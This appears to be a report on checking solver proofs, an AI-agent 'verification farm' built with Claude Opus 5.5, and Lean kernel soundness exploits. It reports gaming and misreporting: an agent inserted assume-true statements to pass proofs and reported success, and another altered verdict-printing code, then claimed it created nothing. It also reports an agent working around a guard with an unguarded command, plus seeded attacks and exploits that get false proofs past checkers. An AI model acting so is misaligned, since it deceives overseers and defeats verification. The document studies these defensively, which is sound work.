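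Pandey had previously produced 121 optimality results for smaller circuits. Each circuit had undergone three separate checks, but the claim that nothing smaller existed rested only on the solver's unchecked answer. He later certified all 121 results. Ten followed from a simple counting argument, and a separate program checked proofs of the other 111. Checking the proofs took 1.9 times as long as the solving, and no result changed.

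Other researchers did find wrong answers by checking proofs. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), the commercial solver Gurobi falsely reported optimality nine times, on four problems, and Exact SCIP, a solver meant to avoid rounding errors, gave four wrong results.

The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* now require every entrant to print its solution when it answers "satisfiable", and entrants in the main track to supply a proof when they answer "unsatisfiable". Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) report in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the largest of these proofs are approaching a terabyte, and that in the worst case proofs grow exponentially with the size of the problem unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. In a contest on a related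 class of problems, the organisers capped proofs at 100 gigabytes and allowed five hours to check each one, compared with one hour to solve most problems, according to CRIL, the French laboratory that supplied the computers. Checking an "unsatisfiable" answer can therefore take longer than finding it, but it has the advantage that the checker can be far simpler than the solver.

### A refutation in two steps

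*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses *LRAT*, a proof format for SAT solvers, to refute the four clauses above. An LRAT proof adds new clauses one at a time. Each new clause comes with a *hint*, a list of the earlier clauses that justify it, in the order the checker should use them.

Step 5 adds the clause "A runs", with clauses 1 and 2 as the hint. The checker assumes the opposite, that A is off. Clause 1 now has only one alternative left, so B must run. Clause 2 then has none left, since A is off and B is running. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so the checker accepts "A runs" as clause 5.

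Step 6 adds the *empty clause*, which has no alternatives and so can never hold. Its hint is 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 requires A to run, clause 3 then requires B to run, and clause 4 has no alternative left. Accepting the empty clause means that the original conditions contradict each other.

If 1 stands for "A runs" and 2 for "B runs", the whole proof is two lines. Each line gives the number of the new clause, then its alternatives, then its hint. The alternatives and the hint each end with a zero.

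```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so a DRAT checker has to find which clauses have been reduced to a single alternative. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) identifies this as the most time-consuming part of checking. One step may require thousands of such deductions, and each can involve searching a very long list of clauses. An LRAT checker goes straight to the clauses named in the hint, so it needs no search and little code.

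The hints don't have to be trusted, because a bad hint can't make a sound checker accept a false step. It can only make the checker reject a valid one, which loses completeness. If step 5 had the hint 1, 3, the checker would again assume that A is off and deduce from clause 1 that B runs. Clause 3 would then hold because A is off, so the checker would find no contradiction and would reject the step, even though the clause "A runs" is a correct conclusion.

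In the approach used by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, the solver writes a DRAT proof, a fast unverified tool adds hints, and a small checker that has itself been proved correct accepts or rejects the proof. They built two such checkers, using the theorem provers Coq and ACL2.

LRAT also allows steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses but can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. For example, a proof can introduce a third station, C, that no other clause mentions, and add "C runs". The earlier clauses don't imply this, but any schedule for A and B can be extended to satisfy it by running C. Deleting a clause is always allowed, because removing a condition can't create a contradiction.

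### A verification farm

A proof makes an "unsatisfiable" answer checkable, but many users of solvers, including program verifiers such as Verus, never request one. Verus checks programs written in Rust. The programmer specifies what each function must do, and Verus translates the code and specifications into queries for z3, an *SMT solver*, which extends SAT to arithmetic, lists and other data. Verus accepts a function if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that there is no case in which the function breaks its specification.

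*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that z3 has 519,367 lines of code and its rival cvc5 has 358,294, and that program verifiers do not check solvers' proofs. Software of that size has bugs. Automated testing in *Once4All* (2025) found 45 in the two solvers, and the developers confirmed 43 of them.

The risk grows when an AI agent writes the program and its goal is to pass the verifier. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes how coding agents produced security software with 49,280 machine-checked proof obligations. When one agent couldn't prove some of them, it inserted statements telling the prover to assume they were true, and reported success. Human review caught this. After new instructions forbade it, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. Verus also lets programmers declare facts without proof, which they need to do for hardware and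 outside libraries. *TLA-Verus* (2026), an October preprint, therefore counts an agent's proof only if two fixed checks also confirm that the agent has neither changed the task nor faked the proof.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a single-author preprint of November 2026, describes what Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, calls a verification farm, which he built. Agents write all the code and proofs, and by default the farm treats both them and the solvers as untrusted. Philipp decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but no human reads the rest.

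For each certificate format, agents first write a specification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every step, though kernels can contain errors too. The specification defines what the problem means and which proof steps are allowed. The agents then prove that the solver's answer is right whenever the check succeeds, and Isabelle generates a reference checker from the definitions.

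Other agents write a second, faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. Its specification mirrors the Isabelle specification line by line. The two checkers have separate data structures and proofs, though the agents writing the second can read the Isabelle files. Proofs for SAT, SMT and answer-set programming (a rule-based language for search problems) each have two checkers, but problems about fixed-length binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic have only one.

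Agents that review a specification look for counterexamples, and each one they find becomes a test that the checkers must reject. After review the specification is frozen, and a guard program refuses changes by the agents that implement the specification. An agent that finds it unworkable can report the problem with evidence.

Every product of the farm has a *trust manifest*, a list of what remains unproved, with a reason for each entry. It covers assumptions inside proofs, the parsers that read input files and the code that prints verdicts. A scanner compares the assumptions in the code with the manifest and reports any difference. A separate agent then repeats all the tests from a clean start, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

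### From SAT proofs to program verification

An SMT certificate needs steps for arithmetic as well as logic. For example, the operator of the battery that holds 4 kWh cannot sell at least 3 kWh and keep at least 2. If *s* is the amount sold and *r* the amount left, the conditions are *r* + *s* ≤ 4, *s* ≥ 3 and *r* ≥ 2. Adding the last two gives *r* + *s* ≥ 5, which contradicts the first. A certificate for this step lists one multiplier per inequality, here 1 for each, and the checker only has to multiply and add.

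The agents modified z3 to write such certificates. Where z3 can't yet justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, which the checker always rejects. The checker traces back from the final contradiction and requires every step that contributed to it to pass.

Isabelle's kernel checks the proof of the reference checker, but Verus checks the proof of the fast one, and Verus relies on z3. Philipp therefore ran the farm on its own fast checkers. Whenever z3 returned "unsatisfiable" while verifying them, it also had to supply a certificate. Both the fast SMT checker and the reference checker must accept these certificates. Relying on the fast checker alone would be circular, because some of the certificates are for its own proof, but the reference checker doesn't depend on Verus. The few questions about binary numbers go to a chain of tools built entirely in Isabelle, with an untrusted SAT solver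 supplying the proof.

A certificate shows that z3's answer to a query is correct, but not that Verus generated the right query. Verus first translates a program into an intermediate language called AIR, then translates the AIR into queries for z3. A validator checks the second stage by recomputing each query from the AIR text and comparing it with the one Verus sent.

| Type of answer | Certified | Detail |
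|---|---|---|
| Verus questions from 20 Rust packages | 3,726 of 3,726 | 3,710 by both SMT checkers, 16 by the Isabelle chain |
| Answer-set proofs | 15,662 of 15,693 | Both checkers accepted each one |
| SAT proofs in LRAT | 206 of 206 | Up to 4.6 gigabytes each |

The full score for Verus is less impressive than it looks. The three fast checkers account for 95% of the questions (3,533). The remaining 17 packages are examples from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and probes that an agent wrote to survey Verus's features before designing the format. Philipp acknowledges that the score shows the format covers the code it was built for but doesn't estimate how well the format would do on other people's programs.

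The answer-set proofs come from 16,015 runs of the solver clingo with 100 combinations of settings. In 322 runs the modified solver wrote no proof because the proof format didn't support the settings, and another 31 runs produced no valid proof. With default settings, 3,521 of 3,530 runs succeeded. The problems come from the same families as the tests the agents had to pass during development, so this result too is better evidence of thorough engineering than of generality.

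Certification was fast enough to be practical. Checking and validating all 3,726 questions took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, about as long as Verus's own run of 1,405 seconds. On large SAT proofs, the fast LRAT checker matched lrat-trim, an unverified tool known for speed, and with eight threads it took 38% of the time. It can use several threads because each step only has to follow from earlier clauses, so different threads can check different steps. It was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an established verified checker, but cake_lpr is verified down to the machine code, whereas Philipp's checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. Philipp calls the timings indicative because other work was running on the laptop.

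### Defects in solvers and in proof checkers

Philipp also compared other tools against the farm's verified checkers and found errors in three established proof checkers. All three accepted proofs that satisfiable problems had no solution.

The first, lrat-check, could accept a final step whose hint didn't lead to a contradiction. In the power-station example, a checker with this flaw might pass a "proof" that clauses 1 to 3 have no solution, although running both stations satisfies them. The second, lrat-trim, could base a deduction on a clause that is always true and therefore implies nothing. The third, drat-trim, misread numbers written in one unusual way, so it checked a different problem from the one in the file.

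Pandey relied on drat-trim to check his 111 refutations. Software doesn't normally write numbers in the form that drat-trim misreads, so his results are probably unaffected. *The covering number C(12, 6, 4) is 41* (2026), a combinatorics paper, uses a stronger check. In it, drat-trim checks each proof and converts it to LRAT, and cake_lpr then checks the converted proof, so an error in drat-trim would affect the result only if cake_lpr also accepted the faulty proof. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* likewise lists pipelines that end in verified checkers.

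Philipp also found wrong answers in solvers. With default settings, z3 reported that a satisfiable problem about finite sets had no solution. Two solvers for binary numbers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, matched a name to the wrong definition. An error in how clasp, the solving engine inside clingo, simplified certain rules removed valid solutions. In one case clasp reported an optimum with costs of 1 and 2, in order of priority, when a better solution with costs of 1 and −2 existed.

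None of the errors in SMT solvers affects the queries Verus sends them. The defects in drat-trim, lrat-trim, Sundance, z3 and clasp were reported on 18 November 2026; somebody had already reported the error in lrat-check. Within three days the clasp developers had fixed both of their defects, and the z3 developers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. Nobody had answered the drat-trim report.

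### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Shah and colleagues designed Sundance, an SMT solver of about 13,600 lines, to be easier to trust than z3. It writes a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer. In their evaluation, they checked every proof, and all passed except one whose check ran out of time.

Philipp nevertheless found a wrong answer. The input to an SMT solver can contain temporary assumptions. A user might assume that *x* is 1, withdraw that assumption, assume that *x* is 2 and ask whether the remaining conditions can hold. They can, with *x* equal to 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, so it answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a proof that *x* can't be both 1 and 2.

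The farm's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted this proof, which is valid but refutes a problem that nobody had posed. If the solver supplies the assumptions along with the steps, a successful check shows only that those assumptions contradict each other.

The remedy is to check the certificate against the original input. Philipp's SMT checkers read the original file with their own parser, track which assumptions are still in force, and require the contradiction to rest only on those. If a proof depends on anything else, the checker reports that only the listed assumptions have been refuted, and the farm doesn't count the answer as certified.

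The parser is part of the trusted base, and two trusted parsers can disagree. During development, a reviewer constructed a file with a symbol that the translation validator and the SMT checker read differently. Each accepted its own reading, and together they certified a false claim. The validator now splits text into symbols by the same rules as the checker, and a permanent test compares how the two read every file in the collection and two million randomly generated or altered inputs.

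A similar gap can arise whenever software translates a problem before solving it. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) study *grounding*, which replaces general rules such as "every station has a backup" with one condition for each station. They point out that clingo doesn't certify this stage, so a certificate may be valid for a translation that is itself wrong. Their system records each step of the translation so that a separate checker can verify it. Philipp's answer-set certificates cover only what happens after grounding, so they don't close this gap.

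*LeanCSP* (2026) describes another approach for constraint problems, in which the proof assistant Lean checks the solver's certificate against the original problem. The software that translates the problem for the solver does not have to be trusted, because a faulty translation can only cause a rejection. For the covering-number result, the researchers audited the translated problems byte by byte and solved all 47 again in a second encoding.

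Philipp knows of three errors in the version of Verus he used that let an ordinary program prove something false. All three occur when Verus translates Rust into AIR, a stage that remains in the trusted base. In each case the query Verus sends to z3 really is unsatisfiable, so the farm certifies z3's answer and validates the last stage of the translation without catching the error. According to Philipp, the farm's own checkers avoid the affected language features.

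The wrong problem can also come from the specification. In his earlier study, an agent writing software for encrypted connections swapped two fields in the calculation of a key. Every proof obligation passed because none covered the order of the fields. The error became apparent only when the software tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

### Testing the checkers

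The farm's checkers have proofs, but its parsers, specifications and output code don't all have them, so Philipp tested these by several methods.

*Differential testing* means running two programs on the same input and checking whether they disagree. The two LRAT checkers agreed on 14,555 cases, including about 3,200 bad proofs that both had to reject. The tests also found six differences in how the checkers parsed problem files, and the farm adopted a single grammar to remove them. To test the specification for answer-set programming, agents compared its solutions with clingo's on 958 small programs and found no disagreement. These comparisons can't reveal an error that both programs share.

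*Mutation testing* makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many the checks detect. Suppose the battery's verifier requires a charge of at least 2 kWh. Changing the 2 to a 1 makes the verifier unsound. Changing it to a 3 makes the verifier reject some good plans but never accept a bad one, so it still meets a specification that requires only soundness.

Philipp's tool made 500 changes to verified code. Eight of the altered programs didn't compile. Of the other 492, Verus rejected 396, or 80.5%. An agent then classified the 96 survivors:

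| Why the altered code still passed | Number |
|---|---|
| It could only reject more | 32 |
| It affected the reading of proofs, which the checker verifies afterwards | 25 |
| The example function's specification didn't rule it out | 19 |
| It behaved the same as the original | 10 |
| It affected the trusted code that reports the verdict | 5 |
| It changed an initial state that the specification leaves open | 5 |

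Most of these are harmless, but not the five that affected the verdict. Philipp added six handmade changes to the same code, and all six passed verification. In one, the checker's reasoning was still correct, but the program printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, and Verus rejected all 23 mutations of that kind.

The parser for binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic has no second version to compare with. The agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 targeted mutations in it, including three that could have led the checker to accept a false claim. The agents added 101 tests, which detect all 18.

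The most revealing test was independent review of the formal description of AIR. The description failed four of its six reviews before Philipp froze it, although the validator based on it reported complete success in every round and the agents who wrote it had passed all their own tests. The reviewers found assumptions that made false conclusions provable, names that referred to the wrong variable and, in the fourth round, the file that two parsers read differently. The reviews were independent in that the reviewing agents worked in separate sessions, but nearly all of those agents were the same model, so they may have shared blind spots that no number of rounds would reveal.

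### Attacks on the process

Philipp then tested the farm with *seeded defects*, faults planted deliberately to see which gate stops them. He first tried letting AI agents devise attacks freely, much as adaptive stress testing searches for collisions, but their safety training led them to refuse or stop. One agent had already altered the trusted code that prints verdicts, yet it wrote in its final report that it had created nothing.

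He switched to a fixed catalogue of attacks, which the agent coordinating the farm wrote. Apart from comparisons between parsers, it had six classes.

| Type of defect | Tried | Passed at first | Passed after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof of a satisfiable problem | 5 | 0 | – |
| Fault between the translation and the check | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
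| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints verdicts | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers rejected every false proof, and the translation validator stopped all 39 attacks on its part of the chain. By contrast, 14 of the 17 defects aimed at the surrounding process got through. Philipp traced them, together with a search of the farm's procedures, to six gaps:

- The guard on frozen specifications covered some ways of changing a file but not others.
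- The scanner for hidden assumptions didn't examine all the code that went into the program.
- The same scanner searched for text patterns, so an unusual layout could hide an assumption.
- Nothing checked whether a test was capable of failing.
- The translation validator worked, but no gate required anyone to run it. It had not yet covered the SMT checker.
- The manifest listed the functions that print verdicts but didn't fix their contents, so a modified checker could print an acceptance for a proof it had rejected.

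Philipp considers the last gap the most serious. It has the same effect as the faulty printing code in the mutation tests, even though the agents had since extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict. The proof covers which function the checker calls, but Verus does not verify that function's contents.

The agents fixed all six gaps, and on a second run the gates stopped every defect in the catalogue. This shows that the fixes work against the attacks they were written for, but it is weak evidence that they would stop new ones. One reason for doubt is that after the first fix to the verdict-printing code, a reviewer from outside the farm devised two variants that got past it, and the agents had to fix the code again.

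An agent can get around a guard without being hostile. During the tests, the coordinating agent tried to delete a leftover copy of an attack, and the farm's guard blocked the deletion. The agent was only tidying up, but it then tried a different command that the guard didn't cover. A permission system outside the farm stopped that attempt.

All the farm's guards run under the same user account as the agents they restrain. An agent that found an unguarded way to write files could alter both a protected file and the record that would reveal the change. Philipp leaves stronger separation, such as an isolated environment and signatures made elsewhere, to future work. Until then, the farm only partly meets the condition that an optimiser can't change its verifier.

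### What remains in the trusted base

The farm removes z3 and the other solvers from the trusted base for every answer it certifies. The remaining trusted base is larger than "a small checker" suggests. Besides the Isabelle kernel, several compilers and the first part of Verus, it includes 5,084 lines of specifications and their mirrors, more than 8,000 lines of parsers, drivers and output code, and 1,357 lines of tools that enforce the process. These counts somewhat overstate the risk, because some of the parser code reads proofs that the checkers later verify.

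Readers have much more to check in some formats than in others. The Isabelle specification for LRAT takes 26 lines, which a patient reader can compare with the definition of a contradiction. The one for SMT takes 489 lines and has to define cases such as division by zero. For floating-point arithmetic, the agents found that part of the published standard, read literally, disagreed with z3 on 12,867 inputs, and they had to decide what the standard's writers had intended.

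Philipp, the only author, describes one farm, run once, mainly with one AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. Other people can rerun the checkers on the same certificates and get the same verdicts, but they can't rerun the development, so the number of errors that reviewers caught doesn't show how many to expect elsewhere. He suggests using a different family of models for one checker in each pair to make shared mistakes less likely.

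No tool can prove that a specification expresses what people wanted. The frozen LRAT specification requires only that accepted proofs be correct, so a checker that secretly rejected certain valid proofs or leaked its input would still satisfy it. Philipp didn't build either kind of checker, but he concludes from the theorem's wording that both would pass all the mechanical gates.

A tool can at least detect some kinds of vagueness in a specification. *DafnyCert* (2026), a preprint, calls a specification strong if it allows at most one output for each input, and supplies evidence that the program verifier Dafny can check. It cites IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. Such a check can't show whether the only output a specification allows is the right one, as in the case of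 the encryption key whose two fields were in the wrong order.

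## Errors in the Lean proof checker

The reference checkers in Philipp's verification farm depend on Isabelle's kernel. Lean, the proof assistant that AI companies use most, also relies on a small kernel. Since spring 2025, people and AI models have found several ways to get false theorems past Lean's checks, and some of these exploited errors in the kernel.

### From source text to a checked proof

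Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q, and returns them in the opposite order. To check it, Lean works out the type of the result and compares it with "Q and P". If the function didn't swap the pair, the types wouldn't match.

People rarely write these expressions in full. They write *tactics*, short commands such as "simplify this equation", and Lean's front end runs them to build the complete expression, called the *proof term*, in a step called *elaboration*. The front end then sends the statement and the term to the *kernel*, a much smaller program that checks whether the term's type matches the statement. If it does, the theorem enters the *environment*, Lean's record of accepted definitions and theorems. Tactics can contain errors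 without making Lean unsound, because the kernel rejects a wrong term whatever produced it.

The kernel checks only the statement and term it receives. A user who accepts a file because Lean processed it without errors is also trusting the front end to have sent every theorem to the kernel and to have translated each statement as a reader would understand it. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which a file redefines addition as multiplication and then appears to prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel has correctly checked that 1 × 0 = 0, but Lean displays the theorem with a plus sign.

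Source files can also contain *metaprograms*, which run during elaboration and can change how Lean reads the rest of the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and tactics. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that a metaprogram can also replace Lean's command parser or write to the disk. A user who builds an untrusted file therefore lets the optimiser run code alongside its verifier. Lean's manual warns that a malicious library can compromise the whole computer, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible".

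### Proofs that never reached the kernel

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Soon after its release in spring 2025, discussions on the Lean community's forum revealed that at least three of its published proofs were invalid. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics, and the other two were for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. Rute (2025) summarised the problem on 5 May in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*.

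The failure was in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. The proofs contained a tactic that looks for suggestions and leaves a placeholder where a proof is missing. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but a bug suppressed the warning and stopped the front end from sending the theorem to the kernel. DeepSeek had checked the proofs only in Lean's interactive interface, where they produced no error.

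Newer versions of Lean no longer had the bug, though Rute didn't know whether anyone had noticed it before. He expected DeepSeek's miniF2F score to fall by only one problem, less than a percentage point. The developer of a proof-checking tool, who posts as GasStationManager, was more concerned about training, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs will keep using any trick that gets them accepted.

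The invalid proofs used ordinary tactics, and the model had presumably found the combination by trying many proofs. According to Rute, people had believed before this episode that only a metaprogram could make a theorem bypass the kernel.

### Axioms, replay and a fixed statement

One defence is to list a proof's *axioms*, the statements it relies on without proof. Lean's *Axioms* explains that Lean tracks them automatically and provides three that are known to be consistent. A placeholder normally appears in the list as an extra axiom. For the DeepSeek proofs, the command that lists axioms would instead have reported that the theorem didn't exist, so they would also have failed this check.

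The list also shows when a proof relies on Lean's compiler. To save time, a proof can settle a calculation by running compiled code, and Lean then adds an axiom because the kernel hasn't checked the calculation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text operation whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition in an extreme case. The company's researchers found the mismatch while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Two different values for the same expression make a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean team fixed the memory fault about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days. The kernel was not at fault, and anyone who accepted only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

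Another defence, *replay*, sends everything in a compiled file through the kernel again. The tool lean4checker does this to catch metaprograms that add a theorem to the environment unchecked. It would not have caught the DeepSeek proofs by itself, because the invalid theorems weren't in the compiled files.

A third defence compares the submission with a fixed target. Someone the user trusts writes a file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof, and the tool requires the submission to contain a theorem with the same name and type. It rejects a theorem that uses a redefined addition, because it compares the elaborated statements rather than the source text. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes GasStationManager's tool, which combines this comparison with replay and an axiom check. The tool replays the submitted file but not the libraries that the file imports, and it doesn't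 protect the computer while Lean compiles the submission.

In May 2025, Rute proposed that Lean's developers support an official tool of this kind and treat any false accept as seriously as a kernel bug. Chris Bailey, who wrote an independent kernel for Lean, doubted that one tool could suit everyone. He argued that replaying a whole environment makes sense for a high-profile result but takes too long inside a training loop. Some developers openly choose speed, including Axiom Math, whose *verify_proof* tool trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle many proofs. Its documentation directs users with untrusted code to slower tools.

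### A malformed number passes two checkers

The official tool is Comparator. Its developers assume that both the submitted source and the compiled file are malicious, and this caution proved useful in January 2026.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January, gives a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. A metaprogram in the file passed the kernel a number that was corrupt in memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then produced contradictory comparisons. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof, and its list of axioms contained only one, which was standard.

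Comparator rejected the proof. The other two tools load the compiled file straight into memory, so they also load the corrupt number. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the computer, and exports the statements and proof terms as text. It reads the text outside the sandbox and builds new expressions from it. The text format can't represent the corruption, so the number became an ordinary one, and the proof failed for it.

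Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, argued on the forum that the number was one instance of a wider weakness. The kernel assumes that Lean's own safe functions built every object it receives. This assumption makes the kernel fast and causes no trouble for honest users, but the kernel can't guard every memory access against an attacker. Böving thought the only consistent defence was not to load such files, and suspected that the proof assistant Rocq had a similar weakness.

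GasStationManager released a fix for SafeVerify five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The tool was supposed to reject unsafe definitions of the kind Hanson used, but it looked for them only after replay had left them out. The fix blocks Hanson's method, but SafeVerify still loads compiled files, so Böving's objection applies to it. A file produced by the optimiser remains part of the trusted base.

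People disagreed about how much this mattered. Hanson thought someone could have used the method to claim rewards on a website that offered them for proofs, though the site was using play money at the time. Another forum member, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anyone but AI companies should care about fake proofs. He was more worried that strangers' Lean files could attack his computer. Comparator's sandbox also offers some protection against such attacks, because it blocks network access.

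### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator's export step stops corrupt objects from reaching the kernel, but it can't help if the kernel wrongly accepts a declaration that survives export, as happened in July 2026.

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

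On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, Bailey's independent kernel, accepted it. The Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives the timeline. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never hold, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a new version the same day.

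The error was in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested if the definition wraps the new type in another one, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler form, and the translation dropped some parts before the kernel had checked their types.

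Lean's front end does check those parts, so only a metaprogram that sends a definition directly to the kernel can exploit the error. This is the reverse of the DeepSeek episode, in which the front end let through proofs that the kernel would have rejected. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 confirm that the exploit worked even with Comparator.

Kumar knew that the disproof was false. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the error as a tongue-in-cheek way to launch his company, which uses a rival proof checker with its own proof of correctness, and reviewers, including the AI model Claude, could tell that the proof relied on a cheat. NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, lists a medium severity score of 6.8 out of 10 from the company VulnCheck. The score is not higher partly because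 an attack requires someone to run the attacker's code.

### Independent kernels

An independent kernel checks the exported text with different code. If two kernels each wrongly accept one faulty proof in 10,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one faulty proof in 100 million. But someone searching for a false accept can build a single proof that exploits an error in each kernel.

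The Collatz disproof got past both the official kernel and an old version of nanoda. That version checked the part of the definition that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated gap in how it checked one kind of expression, and the proof put an expression of that kind in the skipped part. Jeremy Chen had already reported the gap in nanoda, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report about the official kernel, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. If it had, that public report would have helped the proof get past both kernels for anyone who hadn't updated.

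Kernels can also inherit errors from other kernels. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean so that its developers can prove theorems about it. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the verification work had already exposed a soundness bug. But lean4lean copies the official kernel's method for inductive types, so it had the Collatz error too. Inductive types are also among the last parts its developers have yet to formalise.

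Writing a kernel separately doesn't guarantee that it will have different errors. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.1, dated 21 August, describe a mistake in how the official kernel decided whether an expression was a proposition (a statement rather than a piece of data). The official kernel accepted a bogus proof as a result, and so did Nanoda, which was written independently. The developers believe that lean4lean didn't have this error, although it was derived from the official kernel. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty code, which needed its own fix.

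The table shows the result of applying each check, as it stood before the relevant fix, to the three episodes. Some entries are inferred from how the tools work rather than taken from a recorded test.

| Check | DeepSeek proofs | Malformed number | Collatz disproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of axioms | Rejects, theorem missing | Accepts | Accepts |
| lean4checker | Finds nothing to check | Accepts | Accepts |
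| SafeVerify | Rejects, theorem missing | Accepts | Accepts |
| Comparator | Rejects, theorem missing | Rejects | Accepts |
| Comparator and an up-to-date nanoda | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The shared error of August would have passed every row of this table.

### A month of kernel fixes

The Collatz error was one of several. Three days before Kumar published his disproof, the Lean developers fixed another kernel error, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This error did not put Comparator's users at risk. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, exploiting it required a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, where such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

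Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list 12 changes under kernel soundness and hardening. Five fixed soundness errors, including Hulin's and the Collatz error, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five errors could affect people who used Comparator without an external kernel. The other six changes mostly added precautions.

Version 4.33.1, released eleven days later, fixed the error that nanoda shared and another that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. The second error shows how an incomplete test can become unsound. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and its test sometimes fails when they are. That only makes it reject some valid proofs. To save time, however, the kernel also grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had established that A equals B and B equals C, it would accept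 that A equals C, even if a direct test of A and C would have failed.

Each result looked harmless, since A does equal C. But the kernel's result for a query now depended on which queries it had processed earlier. A crafted input could make it build two parts of one definition from different results, and the mismatch led to a proof of "False". An OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits, and nanoda rejected both. The developers fixed the error by storing the result of each query separately.

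The same release fixed faults outside the kernel's logic. A counter in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs, could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and an attacker could have used the resulting corruption to construct a false proof. Older versions of GMP, the library that the kernel uses for very large numbers, could also give wrong results in rare cases. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime or GMP avoid these faults. In separate work, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program with automatically generated inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. Trusting a Lean proof therefore means trusting this supporting software as well as the kernel's rules, unless a second kernel built on other software also checks the proof.

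### Correct proofs of misstated theorems

A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. One miniF2F problem, as people would read it, is

(⁴√11)^(3*x* − 3) = 1/5. What is (⁴√11)^(6*x* + 2)?

The exponent 6*x* + 2 is twice 3*x* − 3, plus 8. The answer is therefore (1/5)² × (⁴√11)⁸, which is 121/25.

One widely used Lean version of the problem wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4. Lean treated 1/4 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 0. Since 11 to the power 0 is 1, the assumption became "1 = 1/5". Anything follows from a false assumption, so the theorem could be proved without any reasoning about roots. In the forum thread *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited this mistake, whereas a rival model, Kimina Prover, hadn't solved the problem. Zhu submitted a correction the same day. Another company, Harmonic,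 had already corrected its own copy of the benchmark.

None of the defences in the table can detect this kind of mistake. The proof reached the kernel, used legitimate reasoning and matched the target statement exactly.

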